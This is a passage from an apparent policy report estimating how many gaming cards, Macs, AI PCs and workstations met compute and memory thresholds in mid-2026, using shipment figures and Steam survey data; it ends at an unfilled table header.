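The count at step 2 stays at zero even if owners modify their cards. Some Chinese workshops fit gaming cards with larger memory chips, but an RTX 5090 with twice its normal memory would have 64 GB, still below the 80 GB threshold.

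### Boards shipped since 2019

Jon Peddie Research counts shipments of add-in boards, the trade's name for graphics cards that plug into a computer. Its figures for the first two quarters of 2024 were 8.7 and 9.5 million, as reprinted by TechPowerUp (2024). Shipments reached 11.6 million in the second quarter of 2025, up 27% from the previous quarter (Peddie, 2025, *Q2’25 PC graphics add-in board shipments increased 27.0% from last quarter*), which puts the first quarter at 9.1 million. They were 11.5 million in the fourth quarter of 2025 (GfxSpeak, *JPR releases Q4’25 AIB report*), 11.8 million in the first quarter of 2026 (Peddie, 2026, *Q1’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -0.6% from last quarter*), and 12.5 million in the second quarter of 2026 (Peddie, 2026, *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter*).

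The percentages in these releases do not always match the totals. One release gives the rise from 11.8 to 12.5 million as 10%, but it is 6%. The first-quarter release reports a fall of 0.6%, although the total rose from 11.5 to 11.8 million. It also gives year-on-year growth as both 28.3% and 8.3%, and only the first agrees with the 2025 figures. The firm may have revised earlier quarters without publishing the new numbers. The discrepancies come to a few hundred thousand boards a quarter, too few to matter here.

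The count fills gaps in the shipment series with assumptions. It uses the first-half figure for the second half of 2024, 11.5 million boards for the third quarter of 2025, and 40 million for each year from 2019 to 2023, since the published quarters correspond to between 35 and 50 million a year. The flat annual figure hides large swings. For instance, AleksandarK (2021), in *JPR*, reports from the firm's data that spending on boards rose by 179% in the year to the second quarter of 2021. Boards also go into workstations, servers, scientific instruments and cryptocurrency mining farms, according to the same article. The count subtracts an assumed 10% for professional cards.

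### How long the cards last

The central case uses AI Impacts' central estimate of lifespan, a mean of 6 years. This implies that 75% of the cards sold in 2021 still work, as do half of those sold in 2020 and a quarter of those sold in 2019.

Two pieces of evidence specific to graphics cards point in opposite directions. The first is a Jon Peddie Research forecast that 193 million boards will be in use (the installed base) in 2030. When sales are steady, the number in use equals yearly sales multiplied by the average time in use, so sales of 40 to 45 million boards a year imply an average of 4.3 to 4.8 years. This is a reasonable basis for the low case, a mean of 4.5 years, because the installed base figure is a forecast and a card can still work after its owner stops using it.

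Steam's survey suggests that graphics cards last longer than the central case assumes. Nvidia launched its GTX 10 cards in 2016 and 2017, and they still made up 4.55% of surveyed computers in August 2026. If Steam runs on 175 million computers, that is about 8 million cards. Under the central lifespan, fewer than 5 million of all the boards sold from 2016 to 2018 would still be in use, assuming sales of 40 million a year. Part of the difference comes from GTX 10 cards that shops sold later and from laptops that report the same model name. The high case therefore uses a mean lifespan of 8 years, with a standard deviation of 2 years.

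The last input is the share of sales above each Step. Jon Peddie Research's public releases do not break shipments down by model, so the count uses the mix of models in Steam's survey. For example, RTX 4090s made up 4.8% of the RTX 40 and Radeon RX 7000 desktop cards in the August survey, and the count applies that share to boards sold in 2023 and 2024.

| Sale period | Boards shipped (million) | Gaming boards (million) | Still working, central case (million) | Share meeting Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
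|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2020 | 80 | 72 | 27 | 0% | 0% | 25% | 30% |
| 2021–2022 | 80 | 72 | 60 | 0% | 2% | 77% | 90% |
| 2023–2024 | 76 | 69 | 68 | 4.8% | 24% | 100% | 100% |
| 2025–June 2026 | 68 | 61 | 61 | 2.7% | 37% | 100% | 100% |
| Total | 304 | 274 | 216 | | | | |

The shares are for cards that meet both the compute and memory thresholds. Multiplying each share by the number of working boards in its row and adding the results gives 4.9 million desktop cards at Step 3 (3.3 million from 2023 and 2024, and 1.6 million since).

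| Mean life | Step 3 (million) | Step 4 (million) | Step 5 (million) | Step 6 (million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 years | 4.6 | 38 | 152 | 157 |
| 6 years | 4.9 | 40 | 182 | 191 |
| 8 years | 5.0 | 41 | 196 | 208 |

How long cards last barely affects the counts for the two higher Steps, because nearly all the cards that meet them are less than four years old. The mix of models sold is a bigger source of error. Makers kept selling older and simpler models after each new generation arrived, so the shares for recent years are probably too high. Peddie reports a jump in sales of high-end boards as prices rose in 2026, which works in the opposite direction, and suspects that buyers were buying before prices rose further.

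### What Steam's memory table counts

Valve (2026) publishes one table of graphics memory and another of card models, and the two disagree. In September 2026, 5.50% of computers had 24 GB in the memory table, but the listed models with that much memory (the RTX 4090, the RTX 3090 and the RX 7900 XTX) add up to only 1.39%.

The 16 GB category has the same problem. It included 27.21% of computers, but listed models that always have 16 GB accounted for only 8.06%. Three others, the RTX 4060 Ti, the RTX 5060 Ti and the RX 9060 XT, come in 8 GB and 16 GB versions under one name. Counting every one of these as a 16 GB card would raise the total to 15.39%. Counting every computer in Valve's "Other" row as having a 16 GB card too would raise it to 24.21%, which is 3 percentage points short. Some computers in the category must therefore have something other than a 16 GB gaming card, which supports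 HotHardware's suspicion of a measurement quirk.

Shared memory is the most likely cause. PC Gamer's *Valve owns up to inaccurate Steam Hardware Survey findings* (2026) quotes release notes for a change to Steam early in the year, which made it report the graphics adapter with the most memory when a computer has several. Windows usually lets integrated graphics use about half of main memory. In a computer with 32 GB of main memory and a 12 GB card, Steam could then report the integrated graphics, with 16 GB, instead of the card. This would also explain why the 12 GB category is only 13.06%, while the listed models that normally have 12 GB add up to 15.9%.

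The 64 GB category fits this explanation too. No gaming card has 64 GB, yet the category held 0.50% of computers in September. Half of 128 GB is 64 GB, and 0.53% of computers had more than 64 GB of main memory. The category also appears in some months and not others. Club386's *Steam Hardware Survey shows 16GB VRAM GPUs and eight-core CPUs* (2026) reported a rise of 0.5 points in July, but September's 0.50% was also a rise of 0.50 points, so the category must have been at zero in August. Perhaps Valve lists the category only when its share passes some minimum. Valve has not confirmed any of this, and the match between 0.50% and 0.53% could be chance.

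The card models suggest that only about 1.8% of gaming computers have 24 GB or more. A regulator relying on the memory table would overestimate that share at 7.4%. The 6.19% that TweakTown reported for April probably contains the same error.

The reported growth in 16 GB cards is also too fast to be real. TechRadar's *Steam survey shows GPUs with 16GB are now the most popular* (2026) puts their share at 25.9% in July 2026, up from 6.8% in August 2025. Of that 19-point rise, 5.85 points came in January alone, shortly before Valve fixed an error that misread some cards' memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Valve says it misreported VRAM capacity on some graphics cards*. Tom's Hardware's *16GB GPUs and 8-core CPUs officially become the most popular configs* (2026) puts the share at 24.50% in June, the month of the reference date.

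The share of computers with only 512 MB of graphics memory fell from 7.31% in Valve's table from late 2025 to 4.27% in January and 2.60% in September. Steam probably stopped reading the small block of memory that a computer reserves for its integrated graphics. Few people can have replaced such old cards during a price rise.

TweakTown's *More PC gamers are using GPUs with 16GB of VRAM than 8GB* (2026) argues that better recognition of Radeon cards accounts for another part of the rise. The RX 9070 XT first appeared in the results in May 2026, about a year after its release, with a share of 1.33%, according to TweakTown's *Radeon RX 9070 XT is now AMD's most popular PC gaming GPU* (2026). Counted by model, the 16 GB share in August was 10.6%, assuming that half of the cards sold in two memory sizes had the larger one. The real rise over the year may have been 4 percentage points instead of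 19, and possibly less than 4, because the starting figure left out Radeon cards that people already owned.

### Months to avoid

Changes in the survey sample distort counts by model as well as counts by memory. Club386's *Valve’s latest Steam Hardware Survey is massively out of whack* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the share of users with Steam set to Simplified Chinese rose by 30.74 points, while the English share fell by 14.74. The RTX 5070's share rose from 2.87% to 9.42% in the same month, which TweakTown (2026) attributes to skewed sampling. Wccftech's *Latest Steam Hardware Survey Reveals NVIDIA RTX 5070 Share Grew by 228%* also links the increase to the language shift. By April the RTX 3060 was back in first place with 3.99%, and The FPS Review's *Trends from the April 2026 Steam Hardware Survey* (2026) treats both February and March as anomalies.

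The distortion was milder in September, when Simplified Chinese gained 7.42 points and the RTX 5070 gained 2.30, to reach 5.86%. Club386's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5070 is more popular than 5060* (2026) reports that the card had 3.29% in June. Valve prints each month's change beside each share, so subtracting the change from the September figure gives the August share, which was 3.56% for the RTX 5070. The count uses the August shares because the sample looked normal that month. They are two months later than the reference date, but the models they cover changed little over the summer.

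The results for ordinary months may be inaccurate. If Valve usually surveys too few players in China, and those players have newer cards than average, the ordinary results understate the number of recent cards. February's results would then overstate it.

The survey has smaller faults that outsiders cannot correct. HotHardware's *Steam's New Hardware Survey Shows Big Changes* (2025) notes that Valve explains little about its method. In Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Ampere GPUs Steam Ahead to 1 Percent Theoretical Market Share*, a reviewer says Steam prompted him to take part on three computers within a day or two, all of them testing a new RTX 3080. He suspected that Steam prompts users more often when it does not recognize their card, which would inflate the share of new models. Some entries also do not represent consumer devices. TechSpot's *Steam survey top GPU changes again* says the entry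 "Nvidia graphics device" mostly represents people who play on rented computers in a data centre. That entry held 1.21% in Valve's January table.

### How many computers run Steam

Converting shares into numbers of cards requires a total number of computers, and Valve has not published a recent one. *Steam Breaks its Own Record* (AleksandarK, 2025) cites two figures for monthly users: 132 million, which Valve confirmed in an earlier year, and 220 million, attributed to PC Gamer. The second may be only an extrapolation. *Valve reconfirm the Steam Frame, Steam Machine and Steam Controller are due* (GamingOnLinux, 2026) quotes Valve as saying that the peak number of people online at once grew from 25 million to 42 million in five years. If the 132 million dates from the start of that period and monthly users grew at the same rate, there would now be 222 million.

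Counting users is also different from counting computers. More than half of active Steam users played on more than one device in 2025 (gamedevreports, 2026, *Valve*), which raises the number of computers per user, while shared family computers, internet cafés and second accounts lower it. The count assumes one computer per user and uses a low value of 132 million, a high value of 220 million and a central value of 175 million, about halfway between them.

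The table below adds up the August shares of every listed discrete model. Where one name covers two memory sizes, half of the cards are counted under each size. The table excludes the "Other" row, which makes up 9.4% of computers, because its cards are unknown.

| Step | Both-rule, share | Both-rule, of 175 million | Either-rule, share | Either-rule, of 175 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
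| 3 | 1.1% | 1.9 million | 1.9% | 3.3 million |
| 4 | 9.5% | 17 million | 23.4% | 41 million |
| 5 | 54.1% | 95 million | 65.3% | 114 million |
| 6 | 56.8% | 99 million | 70.4% | 123 million |

Laptop chips make up about a sixth of the totals at Steps 5 and 6 under the both-rule. None of the laptop chips that Valve lists meets both figures in Step 4. The few laptop chips that do, such as the laptop version of the RTX 5090, are too rare to have their own row, so they fall under "Other". A laptop chip's rate depends on how much power the laptop's maker allows it, so chips with the same name can run at quite different speeds. This matters little at Step 5, since even the common RTX 4060 laptop chip has a peak rate nearly twice the threshold.

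### Why shipments give more than twice as many

The board figures exclude laptop chips, so only desktop cards can be compared.

| Step (both-rule) | Survey, desktop cards (million) | Shipments, central case (million) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.9 | 4.9 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 17 | 40 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 78 | 182 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 83 | 191 | 2.3 |

The ratios are similar, as expected, because both columns use Steam's mix of models. The comparison therefore tests only the size of the fleet.

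Cards wearing out faster than assumed cannot be the main explanation, because the numbers don't match even for the newest cards. Desktop models of the RTX 50 and Radeon RX 9000 generations, which went on sale in 2025, were in 15.2% of Steam computers in August, or 27 million of 175 million. Makers shipped about 61 million gaming boards between January 2025 and June 2026, and hardly any of those can have failed. The survey could account for all 61 million only if Steam ran on 400 million computers, nearly twice the highest published number of users.

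Some of the missing boards were older models that shops were still selling, and others were in warehouses, because shipments count deliveries to the trade rather than sales to players. Sales of older models affect the split between generations but not the total. Across the last three generations, the survey gives 81 million desktop cards, compared with 189 million boards shipped since 2021 that should still work, which is again a ratio of 2.3.

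The remaining explanations are that the figure for Steam computers is too low and that some cards are in places Steam does not reach. If there are 220 million Steam computers, the ratio drops to 1.8. Some players use other services. Epic Games reports a record 78 million monthly users on PC, though many of them surely use Steam as well. Upgrades also add to the number of cards outside Steam, because some replaced cards still work. Peddie reports that 89 boards shipped for every 100 desktop processors in the second quarter of 2026. Since so many office desktops have no board, that is far more than one would expect if boards went mainly into new gaming desktops, so many must replace older ones. The firm expects the number of boards to reach 130% of the number of desktop PCs. If its forecast means what it appears to mean, a large number of boards are spares, sit beside another card in the same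 machine, or are used in something other than a desktop.

### Cards bought for AI

Gaming cards used for AI work in China are one group outside Steam that matters more than its size suggests. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a study by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, finds that Chinese organizations were probably already using American gaming cards for small and medium AI jobs. It cites press reports of resellers stockpiling cards and of workshops rebuilding them with more memory or in a shape that fits a server. The study predates GPT-5's release in August 2025, so its forecasts are based on the cards and export rules of that time.

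IAPS estimated that a well-funded Chinese effort could gather hundreds of thousands or even millions of gaming cards within ten years. Better policy and enforcement would cut that number by about two thirds. Gaming cards are attractive because a high-end one cost less than a tenth as much as a data-centre chip and delivered three to six times the theoretical performance per dollar. Peak rates are consistent with that range. An RTX 5090's peak rate is 0.42 times that of an H100, so at a tenth of the price it offers about four times as much performance per dollar. At the RTX 5090's usual training rate, the advantage falls to about two times.

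IAPS expected data-centre chips to train large models about three times as fast as gaming cards in 2025 and five times as fast in 2035. Even the largest likely stockpile would provide at most a fifth of the computing power of China's own AI chips, though that would still be enough to reproduce GPT-4 quickly.

A few million cards bought for AI work would explain almost none of the gap at Step 5, where the shipment and survey counts differ by more than 100 million. At Step 3 the counts differ by only 3 million, and AI buyers particularly want the RTX 4090 and 5090. A sizeable part of the Step 3 fleet could therefore be used for AI in places that games surveys don't cover. If so, the shipment figures would be more accurate for those two models, and a regulator would care more about the missing cards than about those used for gaming at home. No published data shows how many cards the surveys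 miss this way.

### Low, central and high counts

The low count applies the survey shares to 132 million computers and assumes that no cards exist outside Steam. The high count multiplies the central survey result by 2.4 to match the shipments. The central count multiplies the same survey result by 1.5, close to the geometric mean of the two methods, because neither is clearly better. Laptop chips get the same multipliers, although only the survey covers them and their true ratio could be different.

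The model shares and six quarters of shipments come from imperfect measurements, while the number of Steam computers, the lifespans, the shipments before 2024 and the multipliers are assumptions. All figures are in millions of working desktop cards and laptop chips on 30 June 2026. The counts exclude integrated graphics, even where they can use 8 GB or more of main memory.

| Step | Both-rule: low | Central | High | Either-rule: low | Central | High |
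|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 4.6 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 12 | 25 | 40 | 31 | 61 | 98 |
| 5 | 71 | 142 | 227 | 86 | 171 | 274 |
| 6 | 75 | 149 | 239 | 93 | 185 | 296 |

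## Counting unified-memory computers and workstations

Most of these machines have plenty of memory and a low computing rate, the reverse of a gaming card, so their count depends far more than that of gaming cards on whether a device must meet both figures or only one. About 3.4 million met both figures in Step 4 on 30 June 2026, while roughly 108 million met at least one. Some 1.6 million reach Step 2 on memory alone, which no gaming card does. Shipments are fairly well known, but estimates of the memory in the machines rest mostly on judgement, because makers do not publish unit sales by memory size.

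### Which machines pass

The table gives the largest memory size for most machines and a common size for the laptops. Nvidia's rates are its advertised figures converted to dense FP16. Apple publishes no comparable rate, so the figures for its M3 and M4 chips are estimates based on the number of graphics cores and their clock speed. The M5 figures are based on Apple's claim that the chip has over four times the M4's peak graphics rate for AI work, scaled by the number of cores.

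| Machine or card | Memory (GB) | Dense FP16 (TFLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Highest Step, both-rule | Highest Step, either-rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacBook Air, M4 | 16 | 4 | 120 | none | 4 |
| MacBook Air, M5 | 16 | 17 | 153 | 6 | 4 |
| MacBook Pro, M4 Max | 128 | 18 | 546 | 6 | 2 |
| MacBook Pro, M5 Max | 128 | 68 | 614 | 5 | 2 |
| Mac Studio, M3 Ultra | 512 | 28 | 819 | 6 | 2 |
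| PC with AMD Ryzen AI Max+ 395 | 128 | 59 | 256 | 5 | 2 |
| Nvidia DGX Spark | 128 | 125 | 273 | 4 | 2 |
| AI laptop, Intel Core Ultra 7 258V | 32 (16 for graphics) | 33 | 137 | 5 | 4 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 96 | 500 | 1,792 | 3 | 2 |
| RTX A6000 | 48 | 155 | 768 | 4 | 3 |
| RTX PRO 2000 | 16 | 68 | 288 | 5 | 4 |

The two rules give the most different results for the M4 Max laptop. Like an H100, it meets the memory figure in Step 2, but its computing rate is less than a fifth of what Step 4 requires. A 128 GB laptop with AMD's chip also has too little compute for Step 4. The Mac Studio comes out at 28 TFLOP/s, slightly below the 30 assumed in the earlier film studio example, so it belongs in Step 6 under the both-rule.

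Only the DGX Spark, the RTX A6000 and the RTX PRO 6000 get past Step 5 under the both-rule. The Spark does so narrowly, and it would drop to Step 5 if its peak rate were halved, the usual adjustment for 32-bit accumulation on Nvidia's consumer chips. Apple builds its Ultra chips by joining two Max chips, so an M5 Ultra would have about 136 TFLOP/s and pass Step 4, but the count is based on the assumption that no significant number of such machines existed at the reference date.

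### How much of the pool the graphics processor can use

A graphics card's processor can use all of the card's memory except what the display needs. In a unified-memory computer, the graphics processor shares memory with the operating system and every open program, so the system limits how much it can use. On Macs, the default limit is about two thirds of the memory on machines with up to 32 GB and three quarters on those with more, but the owner can raise it with a single command. A Windows PC with 128 GB and AMD's Ryzen AI Max can reserve up to 96 GB for graphics. The DGX Spark has no fixed division, though its operating system still needs a few gigabytes.

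The default limits can determine whether a Mac close to a threshold passes. On a 96 GB Mac, the graphics processor can use 72 GB, less than the 80 GB in Step 2. On a 128 GB Mac, it can use 96 GB, enough to pass. At the bottom of the range, it can use only about 5 GB on an 8 GB Mac.

The count uses installed memory for Macs, the Ryzen AI Max and the Spark. A regulator can read that number from the specification, and a threshold that owners could avoid by changing a setting would be hard to enforce. For other AI PCs, the count uses half the installed memory, the usual Windows limit for integrated graphics. This is a compromise, since their memory is physically shared in much the same way, but counting all of it would make nearly every recent office laptop a Step 4 device under the either-rule.

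### Why they run large models better than they train them

To generate a token, the processor has to read every parameter the model uses for that token. With a single user, the top speed is therefore the memory bandwidth divided by the size of the model. A 70-billion-parameter model compressed to 4 bits takes up about 40 GB, so a Mac Studio with 819 GB/s of memory bandwidth can generate at most 20 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read.

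Training processes many tokens at once. The processor reads a parameter and uses it for the whole batch, so training is usually limited by computing speed. Compute also limits how fast a machine can process a long prompt, so one that generates text quickly can still be slow to start answering.

The next table shows both ceilings. The running speed is for the 40 GB model. One fine-tuning column is for a model with 8 billion parameters, and the other is for a model with 70 billion in 4-bit form. Both use the earlier formula with 30% utilization and ten million tokens. These are calculations from specifications, not measurements, and actual running speeds will be lower.

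| Machine | Running a 70-billion model (tokens a second, at most) | Fine-tuning, 8 billion | Fine-tuning, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacBook Pro, M4 Max | 14 | 24 hours | 8.8 days |
| Mac Studio, M3 Ultra | 20 | 16 hours | 5.8 days |
| PC with Ryzen AI Max+ 395 | 6 | 7.5 hours | 2.7 days |
| DGX Spark | 7 | 3.6 hours | 31 hours |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 45 | 53 minutes | 7.8 hours |

The Mac Studio can run the model three times as fast as the Spark but takes over four times as long to fine-tune it. Neither figure in a Step measures bandwidth, so Steps can't be used to determine which computer is better at running models.

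Many recent models suit these machines well because they use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. A model with 100 billion parameters that uses 5 billion at a time takes up 50 GB in 4-bit form, but the machine reads only 2.5 GB per token. The Spark could generate at most about 109 tokens a second with such a model. A 32 GB gaming card has far more bandwidth but too little memory to hold the model.

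Unified-memory machines are relevant to a rule about fine-tuning despite their low computing rate. Full fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter model takes 128 GB plus activations, which is more memory than any single gaming or professional card in the count has. A 512 GB Mac Studio has enough memory and would process ten million tokens in less than a day if the software reached 30% utilization.

### Macs in working order

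Three market research firms publish estimates of Mac shipments. Gartner's are the lowest, at 22.3 million in 2024 and 24.8 million in 2025 (MacTech, 2026). IDC estimates 23.0 and 25.6 million, according to MacRumors' *Mac Shipments Were Flat at the End of 2025*. Omdia's estimates, reported in Cult of Mac, are the highest, at 23.8 and 27.7 million. The highest and lowest estimates for 2025 differ by almost 3 million machines, or 12%, which is small compared with the uncertainty about memory.

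The central case uses IDC's figures. *PC Market Runs Low on RAM to Grow* (Ubrani and Bouchard, 2026) reports shipments of 6.7 million Macs in the second quarter of 2026, 10% more than a year before. The count assumes 6 million for the first quarter, and 24 million Macs with Apple's own chips for each year from 2021 to 2023. If Macs have a mean life of 6 years, the same as for gaming cards, 124 million still work, of which 63 million are the older Macs and 61 million were sold since 2024. Gartner's shipment figures with a mean life of 4.5 years give 102 million, and Omdia's with 8 years give 134 million.

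Steam's survey is weak evidence of how old the Macs in use are. iDrop News' *The Base M4 Chip is the New King of Mac Gaming* reports that Apple's original M1 chip, released in 2020, still ran 18.06% of the Macs on Steam in December 2025, just behind the M4 at 19.6%. Many old Macs are evidently still in use. But Techlomedia (2026) puts macOS at only 2.01% of Steam users, which is about 3.5 million machines if Steam runs on 175 million computers, so the survey covers roughly one Mac in 35.

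### Estimating memory sizes

Three kinds of evidence can substitute for the missing sales figures by memory size. The first is Apple's memory options and prices. Apple's *Compare Mac models* lists models that start at 8, 16, 24 and 36 GB. Apple raised the minimum on its current Macs from 8 to 16 GB in October 2024, so nearly every Mac sold in 2025 has at least 16 GB, and many older ones have less. On a Stanford University price list, an M5 MacBook Air costs $1,199 with 16 GB and $1,399 with 24 GB and the same storage. A buyer with no particular use for the extra memory will probably not pay 17% more for it.

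In Steam's December 2025 survey, 16 GB was the most common memory size among Mac users. AppleInsider reports that Max chips were less common than the basic versions and that no Ultra chips appeared in the results. This matters for Step 2 because only Max and Ultra chips come with 80 GB or more.

The mix of models gives a third indication. TweakTown reports that Consumer Intelligence Research Partners (CIRP), which surveys US buyers, found that in 2024 the MacBook Pro made up 53% of Mac sales, the MacBook Air 33% and desktops 14%. CIRP's 2023 shares for single desktop models, listed by AppleInsider, are harder to believe. They put the Mac Studio at 1% and the Mac Pro at 3%, although the Mac Pro costs several times as much and offers most buyers little more. The survey seems too coarse to separate 1% from 3%, a difference of about 2.5 million machines in a fleet of 124 million.

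The count assumes that 45% of the Macs sold from 2021 to 2023 had 16 GB of memory or more, then 60% in 2024, 98% in 2025 and 80% in the first half of 2026, when Apple added the cheap MacBook Neo. Weighted by the number of machines still working, these shares average 62%. For 24 GB or more, the count assumes 18%, about a third of MacBook Pros. The shares for 80 and 128 GB are guesses, guided by Valve's finding that 0.53% of all Steam computers had more than 64 GB of main memory.

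| Installed memory | Low share | Central share | High share | Macs, low (million) | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 GB or more | 50% | 62% | 75% | 51 | 77 | 100 |
| 24 GB or more | 10% | 18% | 28% | 10 | 22 | 38 |
| 80 GB or more | 0.3% | 0.75% | 2% | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| 128 GB or more | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.6 |

The high count is twice the low one at 16 GB and nine times the low one at 80 GB. Better shipment data would hardly narrow the gap at 80 GB, because nearly all of it comes from the assumed shares.

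The decision to count installed memory also has a large effect. With Apple's default limits, a Mac needs 24 GB installed to offer 16 GB to its graphics processor. Counting only the memory available to that processor would reduce the central count from 77 million to 22 million at the Step 4 memory figure, and from 124 million to 77 million at the 8 GB figure in Steps 5 and 6. A treaty that did not define "accelerator memory" would leave it unclear whether tens of millions of Macs were above the threshold.

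Fewer Macs meet the compute figures. In the central case, about 15 million (range 7 to 24 million) meet both the compute and memory figures in Step 6. These are the faster Max and Ultra machines and the Macs with an M5 chip. Perhaps 1.2 million, those with the larger M5 Pro and M5 Max chips, meet both figures in Step 5.

### AI PCs and the large-memory PCs

"AI PC" is a sales term, and the count depends on how it is defined. Gartner (2024) counts any PC with a built-in neural processor, including every Mac with an Apple chip. It forecast 43 million for 2024, twice the 2023 figure. The implied 21.5 million for 2023 is roughly a year's Mac sales, so hardly any Windows machines can have qualified before 2024.

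The new category is smaller without Macs. Gartner (2025) puts AI PCs at 15.6% of the market in 2024, or about 39 million machines, of which 16 million were not Macs. It projected 77.8 million AI PCs for 2025, or 53 million without Macs.

Before the memory shortage took hold, Gartner forecast shipments of 143 million machines in this category for 2026, or 54.7% of the market. Applying that share to the first half's shipments gives about 60 million machines, excluding Macs. But Gartner's forecasts for this category have run high. It forecast 114 million for 2025, then cut the figure to 77.8 million a year later. A cut of the same proportion in 2026 would leave about 37 million for the half-year. This count uses an estimate of 50 million.

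The total since 2024 is then 119 million. Some of these are workstations or laptops with discrete graphics chips, which are counted elsewhere. Subtracting an assumed 30 million for them leaves about 90 million, with a range of 70 to 110 million. Nearly all of these should still work.

AI PCs vary widely in the speed of their integrated graphics. Intel's recent chips with matrix units reach 30 TFLOP/s or more, and AMD's usual laptop chips reach between 12 and 24. Intel's first Core Ultra generation and Qualcomm's Snapdragon X Elite fall just below 10. The count assumes that half of AI PCs meet both thresholds in Step 6 (35% to 65%) and that 20% meet both in Step 5 (10% to 35%). It excludes the neural processors, whose advertised ratings use lower precision.

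AI PCs start with more memory than older laptops because Microsoft requires 16 GB for its Copilot-certified PCs, as Wccftech's *You Might Soon See 8GB Laptops Everywhere* notes. If only half of installed memory is counted, 16 GB is just enough for Steps 5 and 6, and an assumed 90% of AI PCs have it. Step 4 takes 32 GB. Tom's Hardware reports that 35.42% of Steam users had that amount in August 2025, but gamers buy more memory than offices do, so the central estimate for AI PCs is 25%. Only about 3% are likely to have the 48 GB needed for Step 3.

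The count excludes PCs without a neural processor, even though they share memory in the same way. This exclusion is the count's most arbitrary boundary. About 500 million such PCs have shipped since the start of 2024. If half of them have 16 GB, including them would add nearly 250 million machines to Steps 5 and 6 under the either-rule. Some of those machines already appear in the count of gaming cards.

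AMD and Nvidia publish no unit sales for the Ryzen AI Max or the DGX Spark, so this count uses assumed figures of one million Ryzen AI Max PCs and 200,000 DGX Spark machines, with a combined range of 0.5 to 2.5 million. In the central case, about half a million of these computers have 128 GB of memory. They hardly affect the totals at the lower Steps, but they make up nearly a third of the total at Step 2.

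### Workstations and professional cards

IDC counts 8.1 million workstations shipped in 2025 and 2.3 million in the first quarter of 2026. PCWorld's *Workstation GPUs* (2026) gives a lower figure of about 7 million a year, probably because firms define workstations differently.

For the second quarter of 2026, only percentage changes are available. Herrera's *The workstation market softens in Q2’26*, written for Jon Peddie Research, reports that shipments fell 2.3% from a year earlier and 16% from the previous quarter. Applying either percentage to IDC's numbers gives about 1.9 million shipments. The previous quarter had been a record, with growth of 12% according to Herrera's *Q1’26 workstation volume hits record level* and 21% according to IDC's figures. Assuming that 7.5 million workstations shipped each year from 2021 to 2024 and that they last 6 years on average, about 40 million still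 work.

The number of workstations with a powerful card is much less certain. PCWorld puts the memory of workstation cards at 32 to 48 GB, compared with 12 to 24 GB for consumer cards, but this can only describe the upper end. IDC expects 62% of the workstations shipped in 2026 to be laptops, whose graphics chips have at most 24 GB, and many desktop workstations have an entry-level card with 8 GB or less. The PCWorld range therefore doesn't show that nearly every workstation meets the memory figure in Step 3.

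The count therefore assumes that 1% of workstations meet both figures in Step 3, 8% in Step 4, 45% in Step 5 and 50% in Step 6. Under the either-rule, the shares are 5%, 18%, 60% and 70%. For the upper Steps, the low case halves these shares and the high case doubles them. For Steps 5 and 6, the low case subtracts 15 percentage points and the high case adds 15.

Only the RTX PRO 6000 matters for Step 2. PCWorld found it selling for about $9,000 in March 2026, when an RTX 5090 cost $3,699. The count assumes 200,000 RTX PRO 6000 cards, worth about $1.8 billion at $9,000 each. Many of them may not be in workstations. The gaming count set aside a tenth of all boards as professional cards, or over 4 million in 2025, but makers ship only about 3 million desktop workstations a year. The rest presumably went into servers and ordinary PCs, or were installed two to a machine.

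### The 2026 memory shortage

Demand from AI data centres has made memory scarce for other buyers. Windows Central's *PC shipments plunged in early 2026* cites an IDC estimate that data centres will take 70% of all high-end memory chips made in 2026. TrendForce, which tracks component prices, expected contract prices for laptop memory to rise by over 80% in the first quarter.

Omdia tracked the cost of the parts in a typical PC that sold for $699 in early 2025. According to Mynavi News' *世界PC出荷が約20%減、メモリ・SSDの価格高騰が直撃* (2026), those parts cost $435 at the time and $699 by the third quarter of 2026, before assembly, transport or profit. Memory rose from 5% to 20% of the total, or from about $22 to $140. TrendForce (2026) estimated that the price of a $900 laptop would have to rise by nearly 40% to preserve everyone's margins. IDC forecast a smaller rise of 18.3% in the average PC price in 2026,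 perhaps partly because makers could put less memory into each machine.

IDC had warned of this in January, in remarks quoted in Thurrott's *IDC*. By spring, TrendForce saw laptops shifting back to 8 GB, according to Wccftech. IDC's Jean Philippe Bouchard expects manufacturers to struggle to keep their full product ranges available, HotHardware reports. On Steam, 32 GB gained on 16 GB so steadily in 2025 that Tom's Hardware expected it to take the lead by year's end, but 16 GB still led in May 2026, with 40.86% of users, according to Techlomedia.

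Shipments held up until the summer because buyers and shops stocked up before prices rose. IDC counted 65.6 million PCs in the first quarter, up 3% from a year earlier, and 68.2 million in the second, down 4.9%. The drop came after the reference date. IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026) reports 62.7 million for the third quarter, down 20.1%, and attributes the fall to high prices and the earlier stockpiling. Mac shipments also fell, by 11.3% according to Omdia, but Apple's market share grew.

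The shortage therefore had little effect on the fleet in use in June 2026. Macs sold in the first half of the year are about a tenth of those in use. Even if the shortage had halved the share of these new Macs with 24 GB or more, the number of Macs in use with that much memory would fall by only about 1.1 million, or 5%. Unsold stock is a similar problem because some of the machines shipped by June had no user yet. Ubrani and Bouchard mention sellers' concern about high inventories.

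It could considerably affect later counts. An AI PC with 8 GB of memory has only about 4 GB available for graphics, which is below the memory threshold in every Step. Ubrani and Bouchard do not expect relief until early 2028. Until then, fewer new laptops may exceed the memory thresholds than in 2025, even as their processors get faster.

### Counts by Step

The central estimates for each class, in millions of working machines, are as follows. No machine meets both figures in Step 2.

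| Class | Both-rule: Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | Either-rule: Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
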